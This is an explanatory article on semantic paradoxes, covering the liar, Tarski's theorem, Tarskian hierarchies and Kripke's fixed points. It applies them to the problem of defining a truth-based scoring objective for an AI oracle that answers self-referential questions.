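# Semantic paradox and self-referential questions put to an AI oracle

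## How a question about an oracle's own answer can have no true answer

A semantic paradox is a contradiction reached by seemingly sound steps from ordinary assumptions about notions such as truth. The best known is the liar paradox. If someone says "I am now lying," the statement is true if it is false, and false if it is true. The puzzle is traditionally linked to Epimenides, a Cretan who supposedly called all Cretans liars. In *The Liar*, the philosopher of science Norton recounts that medieval logicians classed such sentences as "insolubles" and that nineteenth-century textbooks treated them as traps for the unwary. The paradox began to look like a problem in the foundations of logic only with Bertrand Russell's work, around 1908.

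The puzzle becomes a design problem when the speaker is a machine built to answer truly. An *oracle*, in AI safety, is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. Its designers would like to reward it for true answers and for nothing else. Call the rule that does this the *truth objective*. It takes a question q and an answer a, and gives the pair a score:

s(q, a) = 1 if a is a true answer to q, and 0 otherwise.

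If the question is whether some statement P holds, "yes" scores 1 exactly when P holds, and "no" scores 1 exactly when P does not hold. The rule scores each answer in the situation where the oracle gives that answer. This matters a great deal for questions about the oracle itself, but not for questions like "Is Lisbon south of Oxford?"

This rule rests on the T-schema, the principle that, for every sentence S, "S" is true if and only if S. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gave the standard example: the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The quotation marks on the left form a name for the sentence, while the sentence itself is used on the right. Tarski counted a definition of truth as adequate only if every equivalence of this form follows from it. This requirement seems harmless, and a truth objective that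 violated it would reward an oracle for saying that snow is black.

### Four test questions

Four short questions are enough to show where the truth objective holds up and where it fails.

| Question | Does "yes" score 1? | Does "no" score 1? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar question about truth: "Is 'no' the true answer to this question?" | Only if "no" does | Only if it does not | Undefined |
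| Liar question about output: "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" | No, since the oracle said "yes" | No, since the oracle said "no" | Unsatisfiable |
| Truth-teller question: "Is 'yes' the true answer to this question?" | Only if it does | Only if "yes" does not | Underdetermined |
| Word count: "Does this question contain seven words?" | No | Yes, it contains six | No failure |

The liar question about truth asks whether "no" is the true answer to that very question. If "no" is the true answer, then the answer to the question is "yes", so "no" scores 0. If "no" is not the true answer, then "no" is correct and scores 1. The rule therefore requires s(q, "no") to equal 1 exactly when it does not equal 1. No consistent score exists, so the objective is undefined for this question and does not yet set a standard that the oracle could fail to meet.

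The truth-teller question has the opposite problem. Its condition is that "yes" scores 1 exactly when "yes" scores 1, which is true whatever the score. A designer could score "yes" as right and "no" as wrong, or the reverse, and follow the rule either way. The objective is *underdetermined*, meaning that more than one answer can count as right and the facts don't determine which. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) observes that the corresponding sentence, numbered (3) and reading "(3) is true", is not paradoxical but has no determinate truth conditions.

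If the oracle answers "no" to the liar question about output, the true answer was "yes", because it did answer "no". If it answers "yes", the true answer was "no", because it did not answer "no". Both answers score 0. The objective is *unsatisfiable*, meaning that scores exist but every answer available to the oracle is wrong.

The last question is as self-referential as the other three, but the oracle can answer it just by counting. Self-reference alone therefore doesn't stop a question from having a true answer. Kripke makes the same point by using "Jack" as the name of the string of marks "Jack is short", which then becomes a true sentence about itself. He sees no vicious circle in this, because anyone may name a string of marks before deciding what it means.

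### The liar question that does not mention truth

The two liar questions are different puzzles, because the one about output does not use the notion of truth. It is about which word the oracle will produce, which a microphone could record.

The same question appears in work on a logic puzzle unrelated to AI. In George Boolos's "hardest logic puzzle ever" (1996), a solver must use yes-or-no questions to identify three gods, of whom one always speaks truly, one always speaks falsely, and one is random. Rabern and Rabern (2008), in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, noticed that the rules allow the solver to ask a god whether his reply to this very question will be his own language's word for "no". The truthful god cannot reply truly with either word, and since he is also infallible, Rabern and Rabern conclude that his head explodes. Their companion question replaces "no"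 with "yes", and it makes the lying god's head explode instead. A truthful answerer can give either reply to the companion question, because each reply makes itself true. Underdetermination, like paradox, can therefore arise from a question that doesn't mention truth.

In *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate*, Wintein (2011) distinguishes a question's truth value (loosely, whether the matter it raises is so) from what a truthful answerer can say, two things that are conflated in the puzzle. A god who explodes has not answered "no", so the statement "he will answer 'no'" is false. "No" would therefore have been the correct reply, except that giving it would have made it incorrect. In correspondence with Wintein, Brian Rabern accepted that the truthful god may explode on questions whose answer is "no". Wintein conjectures that a systematic account of such gods has to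 give up the link between a question's truth value and the god's answer to it.

The liar question about output is the more troublesome of the two cases for an oracle. A better theory of truth might give the liar question about truth a third status or a probability, or forbid it. That would not solve the question about output, because the T-schema already works for the statement "the oracle answers 'no'". A stenographer in the same room can correctly report what the oracle answered, but the oracle itself cannot answer correctly, because its answer determines whether the statement is true. A repair would have to change what the oracle may output or what the score measures. The obvious candidate is to let the oracle decline to answer, though that has difficulties of its own.

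### How a sentence comes to be about itself

All of these questions use the phrase "this question", but banning the phrase would not remove the trouble. A question can still refer to itself through a technique that the logician Kurt Gödel introduced, which replaces "this" with a number.

Imagine a numbered catalogue of every English phrase that contains the letter x as a blank. Entry 5 might be "x is an even number". Writing the number 5 into entry 5 yields "5 is an even number", a false sentence but a harmless one. Somewhere in the catalogue there is also this entry:

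"The sentence made by writing the number x into entry x is not true."

Suppose that its number is 812. Now write 812 into it:

"The sentence made by writing the number 812 into entry 812 is not true."

The sentence just displayed describes the result of writing the number 812 into entry 812. That result is the displayed sentence itself, word for word. The sentence is therefore about itself, although it contains no "this" and no name for itself, only a number and instructions for using it.

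The same construction works for properties other than "is not true". This general fact is the *diagonal lemma*: in a language that can describe its own sentences, for any property the language can express, there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. The construction manipulates strings of symbols, and Gödel showed how to express such manipulation as arithmetic on the strings' code numbers. Kripke concludes that self-referential sentences are "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself". The philosopher Campbell-Moore (2015) points out in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that the lemma applies to more than truth. If a predicate for probability is added to a language that contains arithmetic, there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that that sentence's own probability is below 1/2.

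The collision with the T-schema now takes three lines. Let λ be the sentence from entry 812.

1. By the construction, λ holds if and only if λ is not true.
2. By the T-schema, λ is true if and only if λ holds.
3. Therefore λ is true if and only if λ is not true.

Tarski used this to prove a theorem about which languages can contain their own notion of truth. The method also works with a catalogue of question forms instead of phrases. A user can ask the oracle, "Will you answer 'no' to the question made by writing the number 812 into question form 812?" If form 812 is this same question with blanks in place of the number, the question is about its own answer. It is then a liar question about the oracle's output, but a filter that searches for the phrase "this question" would not catch it.

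### Why a filter on wording cannot catch every case

A designer might still try to refuse the dangerous questions with a longer list of forbidden patterns. Norton calls banning the bare liar sentence a good first start, but shows that it achieves little, because sentences that don't mention themselves can still form a paradox together. Take three sentences: the first is "The second sentence is false", the second is "The third sentence is false", and the third is "The first sentence is false". If the first is true, the second is false, so the third is true, so the first is false. If the first is false, the same steps make it true. Norton extends the loop to 99 sentences, and any odd number gives the same result. An even number allows two consistent assignments, which is the truth-teller's problem. A filter that inspects sentences one at a time finds the same kind of wording in a loop of 99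 as in a loop of 100.

Questions about output can be arranged in a loop just as easily. In *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions*, Wheeler and Barahona describe gods who answer "ja" or "da", which mean yes and no in an unknown order. They ask the gods this question, labelled L: "Would you answer 'ja' to the question whether you would answer 'da' to L?" The truthful god and the lying god would each have to answer "ja" if and only if they answered "da", so both stay silent.

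A filter for such loops could not rely on wording alone, because whether there is a loop can depend on facts that the wording doesn't contain. Tarski's liar sentence reads "The sentence printed in this paper on p. 347, l. 31, is not true", and it is paradoxical only because the printer set it on that line. If the paper were reprinted with different page breaks, the same words might refer to another sentence and be simply true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) opens with the same device, "The first sentence in this essay is a lie."

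Although these examples are contrived, ordinary remarks can depend on the facts in the same way. Kripke gives one that anyone could have made in the 1970s. Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false." Ordinarily one would check this by listing Nixon's assertions and counting the false ones. But suppose that they divide evenly into true and false ones, apart from one more, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true," and that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. If Jones's remark is true, Nixon's extra assertion is also true, so most of Nixon's assertions are true and Jones's remark is false. If Jones's remark is false, Nixon's extra assertion is also false, so most of Nixon's assertions are false and Jones's remark is true. Neither man need know that this has happened. Kripke concludes that no syntactic or semantic "sieve" can separate the bad sentences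 from the good ones, because the same sentence can be bad or good depending on what other people happen to have said.

He also repeats an anecdote that closely resembles the oracle's situation. Russell once asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell thought this was the only falsehood Moore had ever told. But if everything else Moore said was true, his "no" was true if and only if it was false. An operator auditing an oracle might well ask, "Have all your answers this week, including this one, been true?" If an earlier answer was wrong, "no" is simply true. If every earlier answer was right, "no" becomes a liar sentence and "yes" becomes a truth-teller sentence.

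Whether a statement refers to itself can depend on a future event. In Campbell-Moore's example, Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says that he has no great confidence in anything the future prime minister says that day. He does not know that he will win. If he says nothing else that day, his statement is true exactly when he has no great confidence in it. Nobody, including Smith, could have detected the self-reference at the time.

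The same situation can arise with a routine question such as "Is the last answer in today's log 'no'?" If other questions follow, the oracle's answer is a forecast about a later entry and may well be correct. If nobody asks anything more before midnight, the oracle's own answer becomes the last entry. "No" is then wrong because it makes the last answer "no", and "yes" is wrong because it makes the last answer "yes". A filter can't distinguish the two cases by their wording, which is identical, and access to the log would not be enough because the outcome also depends on whether another user is about to type something.

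Whether a question is paradoxical can depend on the facts, even when what it refers to stays the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* calls such cases contingent liars and gives the example "It is raining, and this sentence is false." That sentence is paradoxical if it is raining and simply false if it is not. Rabern and Rabern use this effect to get information. They imagine three truthful gods named Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus, and ask the first god whether either (a) he will answer "no" to this question and the second god is Zephyr, or (b) the second god is Eurus. A "yes" means that the second god is Eurus, a "no" means that he is Aeolus, and an exploding head means that he is Zephyr. To determine in advance whether the question is answerable, a filter would need the information that the questioner wants.

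The oracle could also refuse far more questions than it needs to, for instance every question that mentions answers, truth or the log. Campbell-Moore describes a similar problem in formal languages, where the usual ways of preventing sentences from being about their own probability also make it hard to express general statements such as "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief." The oracle would have to refuse "Were any of yesterday's answers wrong?", which its operators have good reason to ask. The filter would also miss some liar questions. If a technician has wired a lamp to turn red whenever the oracle outputs "no", then "Will the lamp be red in a minute?" is a liar question about the oracle's output, even though it mentions only a lamp. It is also a small case of a prediction that changes what it predicts.

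## Tarski's theorem and a hierarchy of questions

A filter on wording fails because the same words can be harmless at one time and paradoxical at another. Another approach allows self-reference but restricts the word "true". It starts from a theorem that Tarski published in 1933, about how far a language can express the truth of its own sentences. Kurt Gödel had found the result independently and described it in a 1931 letter to John von Neumann, but never published it.

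### The theorem and its proof

De Coster (2021), in *Axiomatic Truth Theories and Reflection Principles*, states the theorem for a theory Th, meaning a stock of axioms together with everything that they prove. Th must be consistent, its language must contain "not", and the diagonal lemma must hold for it. Write #S for the code number of a sentence S. The theorem is then that no formula True(x) in the language of Th is such that, for every sentence S of that language, Th proves

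True(#S) if and only if S.

The proof turns the liar paradox into an argument by contradiction.

1. Suppose that there is such a formula True(x).
2. The language contains "not", so "not True(x)" is also a formula. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence λ for which Th proves: λ if and only if not True(#λ).
3. By the supposition, applied to λ, Th also proves: True(#λ) if and only if λ.
4. From these two lines, Th proves: True(#λ) if and only if not True(#λ). That is a contradiction.
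5. Th is consistent, so the supposition is false.

A better set of axioms wouldn't help, because the trouble doesn't lie in what Th can prove. De Coster gives a second version of the theorem that doesn't mention proof: no formula in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. He stresses that this limit doesn't depend on how well anyone can calculate. A designer therefore can't get round it by giving the oracle more computing power.

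Adding a new word "true" to the language doesn't help either. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* describes the attempt, which starts by choosing a set of sentences for the word to apply to. That choice determines which sentences of the enlarged language are true. In classical logic, whichever set is chosen, the true sentences are never exactly the ones in it.

Under a truth objective, a classical question language that includes arithmetic therefore cannot express its own scoring rule. The theorem doesn't rule out anything else. Kripke complains that many writers read Tarski as prohibiting self-reference, when "there are only theorems on what can and cannot be done" in classical logic.

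### What the theorem leaves open

A language can define truth for part of itself. For a finite list of sentences S₁ to Sₙ, it can define x as true if x is #S₁ and S₁, or x is #S₂ and S₂, and so on. A designer who knew every question in advance could write the whole truth objective this way, in the same language as the questions.

Arithmetic can define truth for much more than a finite list of sentences. Logicians rank its sentences by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate at the front, before a part that needs only a finite check. "There is an odd perfect number" has a single "there is", so it is a Σ₁ sentence. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" has a single "for every", so it is Π₁. "There is a number above which no twin primes occur" has a "there is" followed by a "for every", so it is Σ₂. De Coster sketches how arithmetic defines truth for the sentences of each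 rank. The definition first evaluates the sentences that need only a finite check, by coding the steps of the evaluation as a number. A sentence with a further "there is" at the front then counts as true if some number makes the rest of it true. The formula that defines truth for Σₙ sentences is itself Σₙ, but no single formula of arithmetic works for every n.

The liar causes no contradiction here. It becomes a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not a true Σₙ sentence. The "not" turns each "there is" into "for every", so the sentence is Πₙ, outside the range of the definition. It is therefore not a true Σₙ sentence, as it claims, so it is true. The truth-teller, a sentence that claims its own truth, has no "not" and stays in range. Kripke was surprised to find that such sentences can be constructed for Σ₁, because truth for Σ₁ sentences is itself Σ₁. Each is true or false like any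 other sentence of arithmetic, but the T-schema doesn't determine which.

The theorem also allows truth for a whole language to be defined in a richer language. In Tarski's construction, the object language L₀ has no truth predicate. The metalanguage L₁ contains L₀ and a predicate for truth in L₀, L₂ contains a predicate for truth in L₁, and so on.

### Levels for questions

*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, calls metalanguages the first and most popular response to the theorem. MIRI was working on a different way around the theorem at the time. The metalanguage response gives the following rule for an oracle.

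A question that doesn't refer to the truth of any answer has level 0. The phrase "level-n true" applies only to answers to questions of level n or lower. A question that uses the phrase has a level higher than n, so it can attribute truth only to answers to lower-level questions. The scorer works one level above the oracle, judging answers to level-0 questions with the phrase "level-0 true", which no level-0 question contains.

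"Is Lisbon south of Oxford?" has level 0. "Is 'yes' the level-0 true answer to 'Is Lisbon south of Oxford?'" has level 1. The liar question about truth now needs a mark as well, and becomes:

"Is 'no' the level-0 true answer to this question?"

This is a level-1 question, because it uses "level-0 true". Only answers to level-0 questions can be level-0 true, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a level-0 true answer to it. The level-1 true answer is therefore "no". This doesn't bring back the contradiction, because the question is about level-0 truth and "no" is only level-1 true. For the same reason, "no" is the only true answer to the truth-teller question when it is marked in the same way, whereas the unmarked version let a designer choose either answer.

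Tarski would have excluded such questions from the language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few of his successors today do the same. They let liar sentences into the language but withhold the T-schema from them, which makes them harmless. De Coster proves that the simplest theory of this kind, with the T-schema only for sentences that don't mention truth, is consistent. He takes the ordinary numbers and lets "true" apply to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, which makes every axiom of the theory hold.

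Under the rule, every admitted question has exactly one true answer. The facts settle the level-0 questions. Those answers settle every claim about level-0 truth, which in turn settles the level-1 questions, and so on up. The argument needs a lowest level to start from, and numbering the levels upwards from 0 provides one. Kripke points out that one can also construct a chain of languages that descends forever, each with a truth predicate for the next one down, and he leaves open whether ungrounded sentences can arise in it.

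The levels also solve the problem that the filter could not. An unmarked question about "the last answer in the log" may turn out to be about itself, depending on who types next. If the question is marked with level n, this doesn't matter, because an answer too high for that mark isn't level-n true. A program can determine the level from the wording, without access to the log. Kripke, the hierarchy's best-known critic, grants in a footnote that fixed levels rule out this sort of risk.

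The scorer has to be stronger than the oracle's question language in what it can prove, as well as in vocabulary. Suppose a designer wants to prove that every level-0 question has exactly one true answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, applying the T-schema sentence by sentence proves each instance of such a claim but not the generalization. Proving the generalization requires rules about how truth works in compound sentences, such as "a negation is true if and only if the negated sentence is not true." De Coster notes that a theory of arithmetical truth with such rules proves statements about numbers that arithmetic alone cannot.

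### Questions that arrive without a level

People don't mark levels in their questions, and English has only one word "true". Kripke objects to the defence that context and the speaker's intentions give the word an implicit subscript marking its level, because speakers often could not know which subscript they need. To call all of Nixon's statements about Watergate false, a speaker would have to choose a level above them all. But Nixon may have said "Dean is a liar", and the level of that remark depends on what Dean said, which may have been about someone else's truthfulness. If the speaker chooses too low a level, the statement won't cover everything Nixon said about Watergate. Kripke concludes that a statement should be free to "seek its own level" according to the facts.

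An oracle is better placed than a speaker in the 1970s to assign a level to a question about past answers. If an operator asks, "Were all of yesterday's answers true?", the oracle can check the log, find that the highest level was, say, 3, and read the question as one about level-3 truth. This method fails for "Will all of tomorrow's answers be true?", because nobody knows yet what level tomorrow's questions will reach. Capping the levels doesn't solve this. If users may ask nothing above level 10, a question about all the permitted answers has to use "level-10 true", which puts it at level 11.

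In Kripke's harder case, Dean says that all of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false, and Nixon says the same of Dean's. Each means to include the other's remark. If each remark has a fixed level, at most one speaker can succeed, because a remark can cover only those at lower levels. Yet the remarks often have obvious truth values. If Dean has made another statement about Watergate that is true, Nixon's remark is false. Dean's remark is then true if all of Nixon's other statements about Watergate are false, and false otherwise.

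The same can happen to two oracles that check each other's work. Suppose oracle A has correctly placed Lisbon south of Oxford, and oracle B has got a sum wrong. An operator asks each of them, "Is every answer the other oracle gives today untrue?" B should say "no", because A was right about Lisbon. B's "no" is therefore true, so A should say "no" as well. If "untrue" in both questions instead means "not level-0 true", B's "no" still scores 1. But it answers a level-1 question, so it isn't level-0 true, and neither is B's wrong sum. Every answer B gave is then not level-0 true, so the scorer rewards A for saying "yes".

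Raising the mark in A's question to level 1 fixes the score, but B's question then no longer covers A's answer. On a day when A got the sum wrong and B was right about Lisbon, the scorer would reward B for the wrong answer. This seems to me worse than refusing the question, because the objective is well defined and trains the oracle to give an answer that any operator would call false.

The hierarchy can't fully express "Are all your answers true?" for a similar reason. With any mark n on "true", the question leaves out answers to questions above level n, including the answer to itself. The phrase "true at some level" would cover them all, but it brings back the paradox. Ask, "Is 'no' true at some level as an answer to this question?" If it is, the correct answer is "yes", so "no" is not true at any level. If it isn't, "no" is correct, and so it is true at the next level up. A defender of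 the hierarchy has to exclude the phrase, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls explaining why it is impossible "a problem for all hierarchical views."

Adding levels beyond the finite ones lets the hierarchy cover more questions, but however many are added, a question about all the levels belongs to none of them. Kripke's example of the need for such levels is the endless list "snow is white", "that is true", "*that* is true", and so on. Saying that the whole list is true requires a level above every finite one. In 1975 he found no worked-out account of these levels in the literature, and he considered this one of the main defects of the approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia now refers readers to a 1997 paper by Volker Halbach for the mathematics of the hierarchy.

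### Replies from context

The best-developed defence, which the philosopher Tyler Burge proposed in 1979, treats "true" as a word like "here", which has one meaning but refers to different places depending on where it is said. Leonard, in *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox*, sets out the reasoning Burge wanted to preserve. Someone utters a liar sentence. On reflection we say that the sentence is not true. We then notice that this is what the speaker said, so the sentence is true after all. Burge holds that each step is sound, because "true" covers more in the last step than in the one before. The same move gave the liar question the answer "no" at level 1.

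Critics have said that Burge relies on naive intuition for the shift. 张 and 张 (2022), in *论消解说谎者悖论的索引性路径*, try to base it instead on David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "now". On their account, the linguistic meaning of "true" stays fixed while its content changes with the context. Gaifman (1992) gets a similar result by giving truth values to individual inscriptions instead of sentence types. Suppose "The sentence on line 1 is not true" is written on both line 1 and line 2. The inscription on line 1 has no truth value, but the one on line 2 is true. This approach would suit an oracle, whose log records every answer as a separate event.

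Burge anticipated the sentence "This is not true at any level." He replied that his theory was about "true", not "true at a level", and that the subscripts are a theorist's labels, which nobody can use to generalize. Leonard answers with sentences that don't depend on any theory. In one example, a man who thinks he is in Room 398 writes on the board that the sentence on the board in Room 399 "is not true, no matter how you judge it". He is actually in Room 399, and his sentence is the only one there, so it refers to itself.

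Leonard's example is hard to dismiss for an oracle that takes questions in English, since a user could easily type something like it. Burge's reply is more convincing for an artificial question language, whose grammar can omit any way of generalizing over levels. Tarski would probably have agreed about English. Sloman (1971), in *Tarski, Frege and the Liar Paradox*, reports Tarski's view that everyday language is inconsistent because it is universal, meaning that people can in principle use it to say anything that can be said at all. An oracle with a hierarchy gives up that universality, so auditors can no longer ask it some of the questions they would most like to ask.

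### A liar question at level 0

The liar question about output, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", contains no word for truth. It asks only what a program prints, which is a level-0 fact like the position of Lisbon, so the question has level 0 and the rule admits it. The hierarchy guarantees that exactly one answer is true once the facts are fixed. Here the true answer is always the one the oracle did not give, so the objective is defined but impossible to satisfy.

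Moving up a level doesn't help. The marks resolved the liar question about truth by splitting "true" into many predicates, but "prints 'no'" can't be split because there is only one printout. A designer could add a second ranking by time and allow questions only about earlier outputs, but the filter would then have to identify which facts depend on the coming answer. The wording of a question may not reveal this. For example, a question about whether a lamp is lit may not mention that the lamp is wired to the output.

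Restricting the oracle to pure arithmetic is not enough either. Suppose that the oracle is a fixed program whose only input is the question. It answers "no" to a given question exactly when some number codes a finished run of the program on that question that ends in "no". The claim that such a number exists is a Σ₁ sentence, and arithmetic can define truth for Σ₁ sentences. By the diagonal lemma, some arithmetical sentence is equivalent to the claim that the program answers "no" when asked whether that very sentence is true. The program is wrong whether it answers "yes" or "no" to that question. If it runs forever and prints nothing, the sentence is false and the true answer is "no".

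## Kripke's fixed points and questions without a truth value

In the hierarchy, a question's wording sets its level regardless of the facts, which is why the hierarchy gave the wrong result for the two oracles that had to assess each other's answers. In his 1975 paper, Kripke uses a single word "true" that can apply to sentences containing it, and he lets the facts determine each sentence's level. To allow this, he drops the assumption that every sentence is true or false.

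Bas van Fraassen, Robert Martin and others had already proposed that paradoxical sentences fall into a gap between true and false. Kripke complained that such proposals were mostly suggestions, because almost none specified a language that could describe its own sentences and contained its own truth predicate.

He introduces his own through someone who is learning the word "true". The learner may call a sentence true exactly when he may assert it, and deny that it is true exactly when he may deny it. At first this rule helps only with sentences like "snow is white". But suppose he finds that sentence printed in the *New York Daily News* of October 7, 1971. He can now assert "Some sentence printed in that issue is true", and then call this new sentence true as well. In this way he can eventually assert or deny most sentences about truth, but not all of them.

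### Evaluating sentences when "true" is only partly defined

Kripke's construction starts with a classical language that has no truth predicate, such as arithmetic with vocabulary for an oracle's log. Each sentence of this language is already true or false. The construction then adds the predicate "true", and two disjoint sets describe the predicate at each stage. The *extension* contains the sentences to which "true" applies, and the *anti-extension* contains those of which it is false. If a sentence S is in neither set, "S is true" is undefined.

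Kripke evaluates compound sentences by the strong Kleene rules, which the logician Stephen Kleene had used for functions that give no value for some inputs. "Not P" is true if P is false, false if P is true, and undefined if P is undefined. For "and" and "or" the order of the parts makes no difference:

| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
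| true | undefined | undefined | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | undefined | false | undefined |
| undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

"There is" works like a long "or", and "for every" like a long "and". "If P then Q" is short for "not P, or Q". A disjunction is true if at least one side is true, so the disjunction of "snow is white" with a liar sentence is true even though the liar sentence is undefined. Kripke insists that "undefined" is not a third truth value, just as the missing result of a partial function is not an extra number.

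### The stages, and why they come to an end

The construction repeats one step.

1. At stage 0 both sets are empty, so every claim of the form "S is true" is undefined.
2. Evaluate all sentences by the Kleene rules.
3. For the next stage, let the extension contain the sentences that came out true, and the anti-extension those that came out false. (Anything that is not a sentence also goes into the anti-extension.)
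4. Repeat. After all the finite stages comes stage ω, whose two sets contain everything that entered them at any earlier stage. Then continue with ω+1, ω+2 and so on, collecting everything again at each later limit.

Stage ω is needed for sentences about endless lists, such as Kripke's list that starts with "snow is white" and in which each later item is the statement that the one before it is true. Each item gets its truth value one stage after the item before it, so no finite stage has all of them in the extension. Stage ω has them all, so "Every item on this list is true" becomes true there. The hierarchy needed an extra language for this, but Kripke only has to combine the results of earlier stages.

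A sentence that gets a truth value at one stage keeps it at every later stage. If a row of the table has a definite result, replacing "undefined" in that row with "true" or "false" doesn't change the result. "False and undefined" is false, and so are "false and true" and "false and false". Enlarging the two sets can therefore give truth values to more sentences, but it cannot change a truth value that a sentence already has. This property is called *monotonicity*. The sets at stage 0 are empty, so the sets at stage 1 include them. By monotonicity, any sentence that came out true or false at stage 0 keeps that value at stage 1, so the sets at stage 2 include those at stage 1. The same argument covers every later stage.

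The sets cannot keep growing, because the sentences would run out. At some stage an evaluation adds nothing new. The extension then contains exactly the sentences that come out true, and the anti-extension contains exactly the sentences that come out false, along with the non-sentences. This assignment is a *fixed point*, meaning that the step returns it unchanged. At a fixed point, S and "S is true" have the same status, whether true, false or undefined. The language contains its own truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem rules out only for languages in which every sentence is true or false.

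Without monotonicity, the stages may never reach a fixed point. Suppose "S is not true" counted as true whenever S was missing from the extension. The liar sentence would be true at stage 0 and enter the extension. At stage 1 it would be false and leave again, and it would keep alternating.

### Least, maximal and intrinsic fixed points

The fixed point reached by starting from empty sets is the *least* one. Every fixed point includes the empty sets, so by monotonicity it also includes stage 1, stage 2, and every later stage. A sentence with a truth value in the least fixed point therefore has the same value in every fixed point. Kripke calls such sentences *grounded* and defines the level of a grounded sentence as the first stage at which it has a truth value.

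Other fixed points arise from other starting sets. One can start with a few sentences already in the extension or anti-extension, and if the first evaluation keeps them there, monotonicity ensures that repeated evaluation reaches a fixed point that also keeps them there. A fixed point is *maximal* if no other fixed point extends it. It is *intrinsic* if none of its truth values conflicts with a truth value in any other fixed point. A sentence is *paradoxical* if it has no truth value in any fixed point.

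Suppose that an oracle answers in whole sentences and that its log contains these six:

| Entry | Text | In the least fixed point | In other fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Lisbon is south of Oxford." | True, level 0 | True in all |
| 2 | "Entry 1 is true." | True, level 1 | True in all |
| 3 | "Entry 3 is not true." | No value | No value in any |
| 4 | "Entry 4 is true." | No value | True in some, false in others |
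| 5 | "Entry 6 is not true." | No value | True wherever it has a value |
| 6 | "Entries 5 and 6 are both true." | No value | False wherever it has a value |

At stage 0 only entry 1 has a truth value. At stage 1 entry 1 is in the extension, so entry 2 is true. The other four entries never get a value, because each depends on itself or on another of the four.

Entry 3, the liar, has no truth value in any fixed point, whatever the starting assignment. If it starts in the extension, it comes out false, and if it starts in the anti-extension, it comes out true. Entry 4, the truth-teller, keeps whichever value it starts with. Some fixed points therefore make it true and others make it false, so no intrinsic fixed point can give it a value.

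Entries 5 and 6 have exactly one classical solution. If entry 6 were true, both entries would be true, and entry 5 would make entry 6 untrue. So entry 6 is not true, which makes entry 5 true. The stages never reach this solution, because the argument starts by supposing that entry 6 is true, while each stage uses only values already assigned. But if entry 5 starts in the extension and entry 6 in the anti-extension, both stay there at every later stage. These values are also compatible with every other fixed point, since one can add them to any fixed point that lacks them and continue evaluating. The solution is therefore part of the largest intrinsic fixed point, which Kripke describes as the largest interpretation of "true" that makes no arbitrary choices.

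A sentence can lack an intrinsic value even if it is never true in one fixed point and false in another. "Entry 4 is true or entry 4 is not true" is true in some fixed points and false in none. But an "or" sentence is true only if at least one side is true, and making either side true would require an arbitrary choice about entry 4.

Maximal fixed points do involve such choices, and the choices can affect other sentences. Every maximal fixed point makes entry 4 true or false. For example, the sentence "Entry 4 is true, or this sentence is not true" is true if entry 4 is true. If entry 4 is false, only the second half matters, and the sentence becomes a liar with no value. No fixed point extends all the others, because fixed points that give entry 4 opposite values have no common extension.

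### A truth objective with gaps

The least fixed point gives a truth objective. For a question that asks whether S, "yes" scores 1 if S is true in the least fixed point, and "no" scores 1 if S is false in it. If S is ungrounded, the question has no true answer, so neither reply scores 1.

Kripke's construction gives a definite status to both the liar question about truth and the truth-teller question. It does not help with the liar question about output, because that question does not mention truth.

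The case for this objective is clearest with the two oracles that each had to say whether all of the other's answers were untrue. A's correct answer about Lisbon is in the extension by stage 1. That one counterexample makes "no" the true answer for B, even though A's other answer has no truth value yet. B's "no" then enters the extension and makes "no" the true answer for A. If B gave the correct answer about Lisbon instead, the same reasoning works in the other direction. Nobody has to choose a level for either question, and the scorer never rewards the answer that an operator would call false.

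Levels still exist, but the facts determine them. In one of Kripke's examples, a sentence denies the truth of everything in some class. If the class turns out to contain grounded sentences of levels 2, 4 and 13, the denial has level 14.

Kripke's theory also preserves the finite hierarchy. Kripke defines "level-0 true" as "true, and a sentence without the word 'true'", and builds the higher predicates in the same way. Each of these predicates is true or false of every sentence, so every question the finite hierarchy could score has a counterpart in Kripke's theory. The T-schema holds for every sentence that has a truth value.

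The drawback is that a question's wording no longer guarantees that it has a true answer. Kripke accepts this because his theory does not fix a sentence's level in advance, so it must allow for sentences that have no level.

A designer could instead use the largest intrinsic fixed point, which would reward the oracle for solving entries 5 and 6. Kripke makes no firm recommendation, though he calls the least fixed point natural in many respects. The least fixed point also makes scores easier to check, because an auditor can retrace the stages that produced a grounded value, whereas showing that a value is intrinsic requires an argument about all the other fixed points.

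### The strengthened liar

The plain liar, "This sentence is false", looks harmless if sentences can lack a truth value. If it is neither true nor false, then it is not false, and one can decline to call it either. Entry 3 instead states that it is not true. A sentence that is neither true nor false is presumably not true, so entry 3 seems to be true after all. This is the strengthened liar, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says is so named because it can defeat some promising solutions to the plain version.

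The argument cannot begin inside Kripke's language because its premise, "Entry 3 is not true", is entry 3 itself, which is undefined. For the same reason, Kripke's own verdict on entry 3 is not a true sentence of his language. Nor is the claim that entry 3 is neither true nor false, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows is equivalent in this logic to the claim that entry 3 is both true and false. Kripke concedes that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", since words such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" belong to a metalanguage.

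Adding a predicate for "undefined" would not help. Suppose that the language had one, true of exactly the sentences without a truth value and false of all others, and consider the sentence M:

"M is undefined, or M is not true."

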